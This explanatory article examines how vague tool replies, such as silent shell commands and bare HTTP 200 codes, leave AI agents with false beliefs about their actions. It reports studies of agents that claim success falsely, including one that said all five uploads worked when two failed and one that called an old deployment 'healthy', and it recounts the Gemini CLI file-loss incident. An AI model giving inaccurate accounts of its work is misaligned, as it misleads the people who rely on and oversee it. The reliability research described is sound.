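# Uninformative tool return values and AI agents' false beliefs about what their actions did

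## What does an agent learn about its own action from a tool's reply?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools let it take actions such as writing a file, changing a database record or sending an email. After each action, the tool returns some text to the model. Many tools return only an empty string, a success code or a stock phrase like "Done", and the agent often gets no other evidence of what its action did. If several different outcomes would have produced the same text, the agent can form a false belief about what it did, base later steps on that belief, and report it to the person who set the task.

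### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else, so other software has to do the acting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, which is documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, lays out the cycle:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the arguments it takes.
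2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness, the software around the model, reads the call, runs the operation and wraps up whatever came out as a tool result.
4. The harness sends the model a new request with the whole conversation so far plus the result. The model then writes another call or finishes.

The model receives the tool's schema and result but not its code, so it usually can't check what "OK" covers, as a programmer could by reading the function. Each new request also includes the earlier messages, so a vague reply stays in the context for the rest of the task.

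The rules for what a tool result must contain are loose. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires only an identifier that matches the result to its call. The content and a flag that marks an error are both optional. A result with neither is valid, but the model can learn from it only that nobody flagged an error. OpenAI's *Function calling* also leaves the format to the developer. The result is typically a string, and "the model will interpret that string as needed."

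The OpenAI guide's sample code includes an email function that prints its inputs, sends no message and returns the status "sent". The guide's sample answer to the user then includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob." The function is a deliberate stand-in, labeled as such in a code comment for developers, but the model doesn't receive the code. It receives the word "sent", just as it would from a function that delivered the email.

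### State, reply and the gap between them

The state is the actual condition of the files, records or services that a tool acts on. The model never sees it directly. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives the standard formal picture, a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state s. At step t the agent issues an action a_t and receives an observation o_t. Its next move can depend only on the task u and the history

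H_t = (u, (a_1, o_1), …, (a_t, o_t)).

The state s does not appear in that list. An agent can query it, for instance by listing a folder, but the query is another tool call that returns another observation. Editing the history also does not change the state. A harness can delete a mistaken lookup from the history and leave no trace of it, but it cannot restore a record that the agent has overwritten this way.

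For a single write, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use a compact notation. A tool call is a tuple (a, r, S, S'), where a is the action the agent dispatches, r is the response it gets back, S is the true state before the call and S' is the true state after it. They call a tool atomic if and only if

r ≡ (S → S'),

which means that the response faithfully encodes the change from S to S'. A plainer name for such a reply is "fully informative": once you know the call and the reply, only one change to the state is possible.

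The plainer name also avoids confusion with the database term "atomic", which means that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. An atomic transaction can still leave the client uninformed, because the connection can drop after the transaction commits but before the client receives a reply. A useful reply doesn't have to describe all of S', only the part of the change that the task depends on, such as which folder a file went into or how many records changed.

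Mansoor and colleagues trace agents' false beliefs about their actions to two separate channels. The effect channel is the path by which an action changes the state, and the response channel is the path by which an acknowledgement gets back to the agent. In software, the two are only loosely connected. The line of code that writes the record is usually not the line that composes the reply, and the reply may then have to cross a network that can delay or lose it. Mansoor and colleagues later tested a wrapper that checks the state before any retry.

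They conclude that an agent's belief can diverge from the truth even when the agent and the tool both work correctly. This seems clearly right for a lost acknowledgement. It is less convincing for another of their examples, a compound operation that applies only some of its effects but still returns a success code, which many engineers would call a defect in the tool. The agent is in the same position either way, because it sees only the tool's response.

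### Four ways a reply can fall short

| What comes back | Example |
|---|---|
| A true reply that omits the effect | A file tool returns "OK", and the file is in a temporary folder instead of the project folder. |
| A success reply to a call that did nothing, or did something else | An update returns "success", but no record had the given ID, so nothing changed. |
| An error reply to a call that took effect | A payment service returns a server error, and the customer's card carries the charge. |
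| No reply at all | A request to deploy new software times out, and the deployment may or may not be running. |

When a reply omits an action's effect, what it says is true, but the agent fills the gap from its own expectations. A false success is worse because the reply contradicts the actual state, and the agent can't discover this by reading the reply more carefully. The distinction is not always clear in practice. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated calendar service that had renamed one of its fields from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had already scheduled an event under the old name used the old name again. The service ignored the unknown field, stored an event with no participants and returned {"accepted": true}, the same reply it gives to a correct call.

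That reply was literally true, because the service did accept the request. Network engineers have long distinguished between acknowledging that a message arrived and acknowledging that the receiver acted on it, and this reply is closer to the first. For the user, it is still a silent failure, because the call reported success but did not do what the user wanted. The agent's earlier, successful call made things worse by giving the agent an expectation about what "accepted" meant.

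A no-op is a call that runs without error and changes nothing. A "success" reply to a no-op is sometimes acceptable. For example, if an agent tries to close a ticket that is already closed, a reply of "success" doesn't mislead the agent about the ticket's state. The reply is a problem when the agent needed the call to change something and it didn't.

An empty reply is different from no reply. With an empty string, the call has finished and the envelope shows no error, so the agent is in effect reading a very short success message. With a timeout, the harness has stopped waiting but must still put something into the model's context, typically its own error message, which carries no information about what the service did. The likely mistakes also differ. The agent tends to leave bad work in place after an omission or a false success, but after a misleading error or a timeout it may repeat work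 that already succeeded.

In all four cases, different outcomes can give the agent exactly the same reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls such outcomes observation-equivalent. (Its formal definition, which leads to a proof about the limits of checking, also requires that any lookup the agent makes before the effect becomes visible give the same result.) A timeout fits at least three outcomes: the request never ran, it ran but the answer got lost, or it is still on its way and will run later. A server error can follow a write that happened or one that didn't. Even an ordinary success message can follow a request that the network delivered twice and the service carried out both times. In the notation above, a reply is not fully informative when different values of S' give the same r, as they do in these cases.

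Li tested whether agents can detect differences in outcome that a tool's reply doesn't show, using simulated services whose replies were byte-for-byte identical across the hidden outcomes. The agent's first step after a timeout was the same in 87% of paired runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had gone through, compared with 82% of pairs of independent runs with the same hidden outcome. The hidden outcome therefore had no detectable influence on the agent's next step. This is expected, because better reasoning can't recover a difference that the reply doesn't contain.

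### What a bare "OK" is worth

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose an agent writes a file and is 90% sure that it will land in the intended folder. The other 10% covers the possibility that the tool interprets the path relative to some other folder. The tool returns "OK" wherever the file lands. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence after the reply should be

P(right folder | "OK") = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

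The tool replies "OK" with probability 1 whether the file went to the right folder or the wrong one, so an agent that was 90% sure of the right folder should still be 90% sure. The reply rules out outcomes that would have produced an error, such as a full disk, but it doesn't indicate where the file is. A reply that named the final path would move the agent's confidence to 100% or to zero.

Suppose the tool returned an error in half of the cases where the file would go astray. Then "OK" would be some evidence of success, and the agent's confidence should rise from 90% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the tool returns something else when things go wrong. The agent has to guess at that reliability, because it depends on the tool's code and the agent has only a schema and a short description.

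If the agent makes ten independent writes of this kind, the chance that all ten landed where it believes is 0.9^10, about 35%, and on average one file is in the wrong place. An agent that took each "OK" as confirmation would be nearly certain that all ten had landed correctly. With the tool that catches half of the agent's misplacements, the chance is still only about 58%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If all ten writes rest on one belief about the current folder, they succeed or fail together, with a 90% chance that all ten files are in the right place and a 10% chance that all ten are misplaced. Real sessions probably fall in between, since only some mistakes share a cause.

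### False beliefs and false reports

An agent's "belief" here means what the agent takes for granted in its later calls and messages, so the term requires no theory of machine minds. A belief is false when it doesn't match the actual state of the environment. A false report is a wrong statement to the user. Uninformative replies affect an agent's beliefs directly and its reports through those beliefs.

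Many false reports have nothing to do with uninformative replies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim of completion that the state contradicts, and finds rates between 13% and 89% for individual models on two benchmarks. Some of those agents only looked things up and then claimed to be finished. They made no writes, so no reply to a write could have misled them. *HINTBench* (2026) has a category for agents that report success after a tool has returned a failure. In one of its examples, three files upload, two fail, and the agent reports that all five uploaded. The agent misreported an informative reply, so a richer one would probably not have helped.

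It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of error an agent has made. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses where they saw only camera images and got no signal that an action had worked. Each agent had to end with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house. One model brought about the required state in 40.4% of episodes, and both did so and reported it correctly in 37.1%. For the other model, the figures were 39.9% and 17.4%. Doing the task and reporting it correctly are evidently separate abilities. Chen and colleagues rightly don't infer an internal cause from a wrong report, because an agent that misjudged the state can leave the same record as one that ends every task with "success" out of habit.

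The calendar experiment is better evidence on whether agents hold a false belief or report carelessly. When the service's documentation was complete but the agents relied on out-of-date experience, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. Xu and colleagues found that when agents used the outdated form of the call and then looked up what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Looking should have made little difference if the agents were indifferent to the truth. The agents that looked were not a random sample, and one model looked after every write, but the pattern fits a false belief much better than it fits careless reporting.

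Li found something similar with duplicated actions. In 90% of the episodes where an agent carried out an action more times than it should have, the agent described the task as completed in its final report. The report form had a field for operations with uncertain outcomes, and in 80% of the episodes with duplicated actions, the agent both reported completion and left that field empty.

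## Why can a shell command that prints nothing leave an agent wrong about its files?

Most coding agents have a tool that passes commands to a shell, the program that runs typed instructions such as "move this file" or "list this folder". *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the documentation for this tool in Google's Gemini CLI agent, lists the main fields of the result: the command, the directory it ran in, two streams of text and an exit code. For many everyday file commands, both streams are empty and the exit code is 0, so an agent can get the same reply after quite different changes to its files.

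### Exit codes and silence

An exit code is a whole number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. On Unix-like systems it ranges from 0 to 255, where zero means success and any other value means failure. The program writes results to standard output and warnings and error messages to standard error, so a script can save the results separately.

By convention, a Unix command that succeeds and has no results to output prints nothing. This made sense in the 1970s, when many terminals printed slowly onto paper. It still makes sense because a pipe feeds one program's standard output into another program as input, so a message like "Done!" would end up in the data. Scripts don't need the message because they can check the exit code.

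Commands that print nothing also worked well for people at a keyboard, who usually already knew what the command didn't tell them. Someone who types a command to move a file into a folder has often made that folder or recently seen it in a listing, but an agent may only have inferred from the wording of a request that the folder exists.

An exit code has 255 values for failure and one for success, so all successful outcomes return the same code. If the command also prints nothing, the agent gets the same reply for all of them. Some harnesses replace the empty output with a fixed sentence, as the coding agent SWE-agent does, but the agent still can't tell the outcomes apart from that sentence.

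### One move command, three results

The command `mv draft.txt archive` looks like an instruction to put a file in a folder. It does that only if the folder exists. The two other common starting states give different results:

```
          archive is a folder    archive doesn't exist    archive is a file

Before    archive/               draft.txt                archive   (old text)
          draft.txt                                       draft.txt (new text)

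After     archive/               archive   (new text)     archive   (new text)
            draft.txt

Output    none                   none                     none
Exit code 0                      0                        0
```

A silent `mv` can leave an agent wrong about its files because the command both moves and renames. GNU's *mv* manual, which covers the version on most Linux systems, gives one form with a source and a new name, and another with one or more sources and a directory. With a single source, the two forms look the same. When it runs, `mv` chooses between them by checking whether the last argument is an existing directory, which the agent may not know.

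If `archive` doesn't exist, `mv` only renames the draft. An agent that later opens `archive/draft.txt` will get an error and can work out what happened. If `archive` is a file, `mv` replaces that file and its old text is lost. GNU `mv` asks for confirmation before replacing a write-protected file, but only if its standard input is a terminal, and it often isn't when a harness runs the command.

The last two file trees are identical. If the agent lists the folder after the move, it will learn that `archive` is a file, but not whether the move destroyed an older file with that name. It needs a listing from before the move to find that out.

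Moving several files at once is safer than moving one, because `mv` can't give two files the same name. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on the site frontpage, one commenter tried to move three files to a path that didn't exist and got "No such file or directory". Another moved one file to a nonexistent path and got exit code 0. An agent that has seen the error when moving several files could easily expect it when moving one.

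Copying has a similar trap. Here is `cp -r src dst`, which copies a folder and its contents, run twice in a row:

```
Before run 1     After run 1     After run 2

src/             src/            src/
  a.txt            a.txt           a.txt
                 dst/            dst/
                   a.txt           a.txt
                                   src/
                                     a.txt
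```

Both runs print nothing and exit with 0. The first run creates `dst` as a copy of `src`. Because `dst` now exists, the second run puts its copy inside it, at `dst/src`. If the agent edited `src/a.txt` between the runs and wanted to refresh the copy, the new version is at `dst/src/a.txt`, and a program that reads `dst/a.txt` still gets the old one.

### Commands that succeed without changing anything

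Other commands exit with 0 whether or not they changed anything.

| Command | What may have happened, given no output and exit code 0 |
|---|---|
| `rm -f notes.txt` | It deleted the file, or no file had that name. |
| `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' config.ini` | It replaced the text, or the text wasn't in the file. |
| `mkdir -p build/out` | It made the folder, or the folder already existed, perhaps full of old files. |

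`rm -f` and `mkdir -p` are designed to succeed silently when there is nothing to do. A script often just needs a certain result, such as a folder existing, whether or not the command produced it. Doing nothing is harmless as long as the path is right. But if the agent is in the wrong folder or has misspelled the name, `rm -f` exits with 0 and the file the agent meant to delete is still there.

The `sed` case is worse, since an agent that edits a setting nearly always needs the edit to happen. A stray space in the search pattern is enough to prevent it. Checking the file's modification time doesn't help, because GNU `sed -i` writes a fresh copy of the file even when nothing matched. Using `s/8080/9090/w /dev/stdout` makes `sed` print each line that changed, though not the old text or the line number.

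A pipeline can hide a failure because, by default, the shell returns only the exit code of the last command. In `pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz`, the database export can fail halfway while `gzip` compresses whatever arrived and exits with 0. The only trace may be a line on standard error, which the agent won't see if the command discards that stream. In the Bash shell, `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return a nonzero code if any stage fails. It can also make a pipeline return a nonzero code when nothing went wrong. For example, `head` may close the pipe after reading the ten lines it needs, which can cause the program feeding it to stop with a nonzero code.

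A successful search with `grep`, which looks for text in files, can be mistaken for a failure. `grep` exits with 0 if it finds a match, 1 if it finds none and 2 if there was an error. If an agent searches a log for the word "error" and gets exit code 1, the word isn't there, which is good news. But a harness that marks every nonzero code as an error will present the result as a failed call. The agent can avoid the confusion if it receives the exit code as well as the harness's error flag.

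### What should a skipped file return?

The `-n` (`--no-clobber`) option tells `mv` and `cp` not to overwrite existing files. The maintainers of GNU coreutils, the package that contains both commands, changed their minds twice in about a year on whether skipping a file this way counts as success.

| Version of coreutils | Exit code when `mv -n` skips a file | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 and earlier | 0 | none |
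| 9.2 | 1 | none |
| 9.3 and 9.4 | 1 | an error message |
| 9.5 and later | 0 | none |

A bug log from GNU (2023) contains the argument for the first change. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, an exit code of zero from `cp` means that all files were copied successfully, but `cp -n A B` copies nothing when B exists. Version 9.2 therefore returned a failure in that case. A second log from GNU (2023) records the complaints that followed, including one about a build script that broke in the Gentoo distribution. On a mailing list of openSUSE (2023), another Linux distribution, a user warned that many scripts might break, and thought the whole purpose of `-n` had been to avoid a nonzero code.

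Both sides had a point, because skipping the copy with `-n` is fine for someone who only needs a file of that name to exist, but not for someone who needs this particular file copied.

Pádraig Brady, a coreutils maintainer, then tried to serve both. In April 2023, Brady added the error message (Brady, 2023, *cp -n*), and a companion patch added `--update=none` for people who wanted the old silent skip (Brady, 2023). In February 2024, Brady returned `-n` to a silent skip with exit code 0 and added a note that it is deprecated because platforms handle it differently (Brady, 2024, *cp --no-clobber behavior has changed*). A new option, `--update=none-fail`, reports each skipped file and returns a failure.

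An agent that runs `mv -n` can't interpret the exit code unless it knows the version of `mv`. The GNU manual may not help, because it still describes `-n` (`--no-clobber`) for `mv` as an option that will "silently fail", while its entry for `--update=none` treats a skip under `--no-clobber` as not a failure. Brady's patch reworded the entry for `cp` but not the one for `mv`.

A bug in the new option shows how little even programmers can learn from an exit code. Fidan (2024), in *cp doesn't recognize the new --update=none-fail option*, reported that `cp` rejected it. The patch had added the new value to the list that `mv` accepts but not to the one for `cp`. Its automated test ran `cp --update=none-fail` against an existing file and checked for exit code 1 and two unchanged files. The test would have passed whether `cp` declined to overwrite the file or stopped because it didn't understand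 the option.

### Flags that make the reply more informative

GNU `mv` has several options that narrow down what a success can mean. None of them is enough alone.

| Option | What it adds | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|
| `-v` | Prints the old and new path | Whether the move replaced an older file |
| `-n` | Protects an existing file | Any sign that it skipped the move |
| `--update=none-fail` | Protects the file and returns an error | Where the file went, if the move succeeded |
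| `-b` | Keeps a replaced file as a backup | Any mention of the backup, unless `-v` is also on |
| `-t archive` | Fails unless `archive` is an existing folder | Whether it replaced a file of the same name in the folder |
| `-T` | Treats `archive` as the file's new name, never as a folder to move into | Whether it replaced an older file |

In the earlier example, `-v` prints `renamed 'draft.txt' -> 'archive/draft.txt'` when `archive` is a folder, and `renamed 'draft.txt' -> 'archive'` in both other cases. Adding `-b` distinguishes those two, because the line then ends with the backup's name if there was a file to back up. Combining `-v` with `-n` also partly works. In the tests that came with the 2024 patch, Brady expects no output for a skipped file, so no output means that nothing moved, whereas with plain `mv` it means that the move succeeded.

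Probably the best single command is

`mv -v --update=none-fail -t archive draft.txt`

It fails if `archive` isn't a folder or already contains a `draft.txt`, and otherwise prints the resulting path. That path is relative to the current directory, so an agent that is wrong about which directory it's in will still be wrong about where the file went. A harness can return the current directory with every result, as Gemini CLI does, so that the agent can tell where the file is.

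`cp -rT src dst` copies the contents of `src` directly into `dst` on every run, so the second run updates the copy instead of nesting a second one inside it. It won't delete files from `dst` that no longer exist in `src`.

These options aren't available everywhere. `--update=none-fail` needs a recent coreutils, and the `mv` and `cp` that come with macOS lack `-t` and `-T`. A trailing slash is more portable, as in `mv draft.txt archive/`, which fails if `archive` is missing or is a file but can still overwrite an existing `draft.txt` inside the folder. The agent also has to choose to use these safeguards, and it will presumably do so least often when it is confident about the directory layout. This is one reason to give agents redesigned file tools.

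### The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

The best-known case of an agent losing files because it was wrong about a folder also shows how hard such cases are to reconstruct. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware who says he is not a developer, was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the date as July 21, 2025.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". The agent answered that it couldn't rename its own working folder and suggested a different approach. It ran `mkdir` to make a folder of that name one level up, and then ran

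`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

A commenter in the frontpage thread who read the transcript says the agent then found subfolders still in place, because the wildcard matches only files, and tried to move them separately. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for the files, couldn't find them and apologized at length. Mashable's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, adds that Google did not respond to a request for comment.

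Gupta published an explanation that WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and Mashable both repeated. In his account, `mkdir` failed and the agent didn't notice. Windows `move` renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file would have taken the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and had used AI to help with the explanation.

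konomi.app's tutorial *Move to a Different Directory* confirms part of the explanation, that `move` renames a single file if the destination path doesn't exist. But it also warns that using a wildcard to move several files to a missing folder causes an error. A commenter in the frontpage thread gave the error message as "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". If this is right, the command Gupta blamed would have stopped and left the files where they were.

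Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming, but it doesn't describe what happens when the destination is missing. It does state that `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless a batch script runs it. For the files to be overwritten as Gupta described, the agent would have had to move them one at a time with confirmation turned off. One commenter suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands through a batch file. *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, from Gemini CLI's documentation at the time, specifies `cmd.exe /c`, which passes a single command to the older Windows shell. Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't specify whether that counts as a batch script.

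The explanation also fails in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, where `move` is another name for the command Move-Item. Microsoft's *Move-Item* gives an example of moving several files to a missing folder. The first file takes the folder's name, and then an error appears because that file already exists. The remaining files don't overwrite it.

The commenters didn't agree on an alternative. One insisted that a wildcard move creates the missing folder, which contradicts the tutorial, and thought the agent had searched in the wrong place afterwards. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and that the command output showed no such file. A third guessed that a security restriction in Gemini CLI had turned the move into a deletion, but had no evidence.

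The account that the files were overwritten is probably wrong as told. If one wildcard move did take several files out of the project folder, the documented behavior suggests that the destination existed, and therefore that `mkdir` had worked. But that doesn't explain why Gupta couldn't find the folder. The record is inconclusive, and the AI Incident Database sensibly uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its entry.

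The agent's apology doesn't settle what happened either, because the model had no view of the disk beyond the tool results in its context and was explaining a failure to an upset user. It blamed its own "gross incompetence" and wrote that the `mkdir` command "likely failed silently", which many readers took as a confession. Its account also differs from Gupta's, since it said the files went to "an unknown location", not that they overwrote one another.

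The `mkdir` failure may not have been silent. The documentation from that period lists an exit code, standard error and a separate error field among the shell tool's return values, and an ordinary `mkdir` failure should have shown up in at least one of them. If it did fail that way, either the agent overlooked the error or the harness dropped it. In both cases, `mkdir` itself would have returned different results for success and failure.

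The `move` command is a better example of an uninformative reply. Windows prints a count, such as "1 file(s) moved.", both when a file goes into a folder and when it only gets a new name. The exit code doesn't distinguish the two either. A command reference at uucp.hu lists 0 for files "successfully moved/renamed". A trailing backslash on the destination would have caused an error if the folder was missing. JP Software, which makes an alternative Windows shell, added a `/D` option to its own `move` command for this kind of mistake. The option checks that the destination is a folder and offers to create it if it's missing.

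According to WinBuzzer, the core failure was the missing read-back: the agent never checked that the new folder existed before moving files there. This criticism holds whichever explanation is right, but the check may have been harder than it sounds. The reader who went through the transcript noted that the agent repeatedly said it could see only files inside the project folder. The destination was outside that folder, so the agent was sending files to a place it believed it couldn't inspect.

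## What does "200 OK" tell an agent about a write?

Many agent tools are thin wrappers around web services. The wrapper sends an HTTP request, and the service replies with a three-digit status code, headers (metadata) and usually a body. HTTP has several success codes, whereas a shell command has only one. But none of these HTTP codes identifies which fields a write changed, and a service can return 200 when nothing changed.

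### What the success codes assert

In *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, all status codes from 200 to 299 mean that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. Four of them matter most for writes.

| Code | What the server asserts | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded. | What changed |
| 201 Created | The request created at least one new resource, such as a record. | Which values the new record holds |
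| 202 Accepted | The server has taken the request but hasn't finished processing it. | Whether the action will ever happen |
| 204 No Content | The request succeeded, and the reply has no body. | What changed |

The body of a 200 reply can supply details that the status code leaves out, but it doesn't have to. For a replacement or a deletion, the standard defines the expected body as "the status of the action", so `{"status": "ok"}` complies. A 204 reply has no body, so a harness that passes only the body to the model will give it an empty string, just as it would after a silent shell command. A 201 reply is more useful because it identifies the new resource, usually in a Location header, so the agent can look it up.

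The standard also gives servers a lot of freedom in how they carry out a write. With PUT, the HTTP method for replacing a whole record, a server may convert the new content to fit its own rules before saving it. It can also change other records, for example by adding an entry to a version history. According to the standard, "the exact effect is only known by the origin server". A success code covers only the moment when the server processed the request, and another client may have changed the record since.

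### An update with a misspelled field

Suppose an agent uses PATCH, the HTTP method for changing part of a record, to update a customer's address, but misspells the field name.

```
Record before    {"id": 417, "address": "4 Mill Lane", "plan": "basic"}

Request          PATCH /customers/417
                 {"adress": "12 Elm Street"}

Reply            200 OK
                 {"status": "ok"}

Record after     {"id": 417, "address": "4 Mill Lane", "plan": "basic"}
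```

In this invented service, the server encountered no error. It parsed the request, found customer 417, copied no fields because it recognized none, saved the record and returned 200. The correct spelling would have produced the same reply. The calendar service that stored an event without participants failed in the same way.

Other replies to the same request would have told the agent more, or misled it further:

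| Reply | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| 204, no body | No more than from "ok" |
| 200, `{"id": 417}` | The server found the right customer. |
| 200, `{"adress": "12 Elm Street"}` | Nothing, though it looks like confirmation, because the server has only echoed the request. |
| 200, the full record as stored | The old address is still there. |
| 400, `unknown field "adress"` | The server rejected the update, and the agent knows what to fix. |

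The mistake would be more harmful with PUT, which replaces the whole record. The server would treat the address as missing and might clear it or fill in a default. An announcement from Kubernetes (2023), a system that runs programs across many machines, describes a similar mistake with the `replicas` field, which sets how many copies of a program should run. If someone typed `replica`, the server could ignore the field and go back to the default of one copy, risking an outage.

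Servers drop unknown fields so that newer clients can add fields without breaking when they talk to older servers. The IETF standard's advice on new authentication schemes gives the same reason for preferring a "must-ignore" rule for unknown parameters. The rule suits programs, whose authors test the field names once, better than it suits an agent that writes each request from scratch.

Kubernetes now lets the client choose. According to Kubernetes' API documentation, the server can handle an unknown or duplicate field in three ways:

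- Ignore: it drops the field and gives no indication that it did.
- Warn, the default: it drops the field, carries out the rest of the request and adds a warning to the reply's headers.
- Strict: it rejects the request with a 400 error that lists every unknown or duplicate field.

The command-line program `kubectl` uses Strict by default, so an agent that misspells a field there gets an error. An agent that makes the same mistake when calling the API directly gets a success code and a warning header. If its harness discards headers, the agent will never receive the warning.

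### Updates that match no rows, and batches that half succeed

SQL databases are stricter about names, and return an error if an update uses a column that doesn't exist. But they don't return an error if the update matches no rows. In PostgreSQL, for example, a successful update returns `UPDATE` and a count of rows. `UPDATE 0` means that the command updated no rows, and according to the documentation, "this is not considered an error".

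A web service can return 200 for an update that did nothing. Its code runs the database command and reports success if the database raises no error. If an agent supplies an email address that no customer has, the database raises no error and returns a count of zero updated rows, but the service ignores the count and returns 200.

PostgreSQL's row count includes rows that matched but already had the new values, so `UPDATE 1` doesn't prove that any value changed. It leaves out matching rows if a trigger, a small program attached to the table, blocked their update. By default, MySQL counts only rows whose values changed, so a count of zero can also mean that the record already had the new values.

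A batch raises a different problem, because an HTTP reply has only one status code. If an agent asks a service to create 50 invoices and three fail, neither "success" nor "error" is right. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list of codes, includes 207 for this purpose. The body of a 207 reply gives a separate status for each item. But 207 is in the success range, and the IETF standard requires a client that doesn't recognize it to treat it like 200, the first code in that range. A simple wrapper that checks only for a code in the 200s will report that all 50 invoices exist. Services that return a plain 200 with a list of errors in the body create the same risk.

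Kubernetes avoids mixed replies by letting each request create or update only one object. When `kubectl` applies a file that describes ten objects, it sends a series of requests and combines the replies. If the sixth change fails, the first five stay in place, so an agent that reads the combined result as "the command failed" would also be wrong.

### Accepted is not finished

A 202 reply does not guarantee that the request will succeed. The server may queue the request and later refuse it, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code when that happens. The reply should point to a page where the client can check progress, but this is not required. *Prefer Header for HTTP* (Snell, 2014), a companion standard, notes that how a client learns the final result is "left entirely undefined".

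Some services complete an action in stages without returning the code 202. In Kubernetes, for example, deleting an object can take two phases. The server first marks the object for deletion, then removes it only after other programs have finished their cleanup. An agent that checks in between will still find the object and could wrongly conclude that the deletion failed.

Deployments of new software also run in stages, and the old version usually keeps running until the new one is ready. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a case from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment result did show a healthy service, but the commit listed in it (the saved version of the code) was an older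 one. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

The healthy status described the previous version. The agent could have noticed this by comparing the commit in the result with the one it had just pushed. Many health checks return only "healthy", which would have given the agent nothing to compare and made the mistake much harder to avoid.

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled work reports. Mix-ups between versions are a small part of the problem. Among 339 claims from cases where the agent admitted the error, 12 attributed one version's work or results to another.

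### Devices that report what a write did

Web services and databases already have ways to return more than a success code. The most general is the Prefer header that Snell's standard defines. A client that adds `Prefer: return=representation` to a write asks the server to return the current record, which saves a separate read. In the address example, the agent would have received "4 Mill Lane" and could have seen that its update had no effect. With the opposite setting, `return=minimal`, the client asks for as little as possible, and the server typically returns a 204.

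A client can also send `handling=strict` to ask the server to reject a flawed request instead of working around the flaw. But a server that doesn't support a preference must ignore it and continue processing the request, so the client may not get an error when strict handling is unavailable. The server may list the preferences it followed in a `Preference-Applied` header. Without that header, an agent can't assume the server applied strict handling.

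An ETag is a label that identifies one version of a resource. Under the IETF standard, a server may include an ETag in its reply to a successful PUT only if it saved the content exactly as the client sent it. If the server follows this rule, an ETag in that reply means the server didn't drop or convert anything. The content may still be wrong, since a database that accepts any field name would store the misspelled "adress" exactly as sent.

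In SQL, the RETURNING clause makes an update return data from the rows it changed. PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* page gives a syntax that covers both old and new values, so an agent's tool could run

```
UPDATE customers SET plan = 'pro' WHERE id = 417
RETURNING old.plan, new.plan;
```

and get back "basic" and "pro". If no row matched, the result is an empty table. A copy of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by begriffs open source explains that the clause returns new values by default and old ones on request. If a trigger altered the row on its way into the table, the result includes the alteration, as another page of begriffs open source's copy confirms. This matters because the agent gets what the database stored, which may differ from what it asked for.

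| Device | What it adds to the reply | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `Prefer: return=representation` | The record after the write | The old values; the server may also ignore the request |
| ETag after a PUT | Confirmation that the server saved the content unaltered | Whether the content was right |
| Row count | How many rows the update reached | Which rows, and (in PostgreSQL) whether any value changed |
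| `RETURNING` with old and new values | The change to each row | Whether a later rollback undid it |
| Strict field validation in Kubernetes | The names of any unknown fields | Whether the known fields have the right values |
| Dry run in Kubernetes | The object the server would save, without saving it | What the real call will do if something changes first |

`RETURNING` with old and new values comes closest to a fully informative reply, because it describes the change itself. To work out what changed from most of the others, the agent needs to know what the record looked like before. None of them helps if the tool doesn't pass the information on to the agent, for example if it runs the SQL above and then returns only "success".

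### How often do services ignore part of a request?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, tested how commercial services respond to flawed requests. They called one people-search service four times and changed only how they wrote two of the filters:

| Job level | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
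| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

All four calls returned 200 with no error. The service's term is `vp`, so the synonym matched nobody. Its ranges use a comma, and it evidently discarded the range with a hyphen, because that call found 160,884 people, exactly as many as the call with no size filter. An agent might be suspicious of zero matches, but 160,884 looks like a normal answer.

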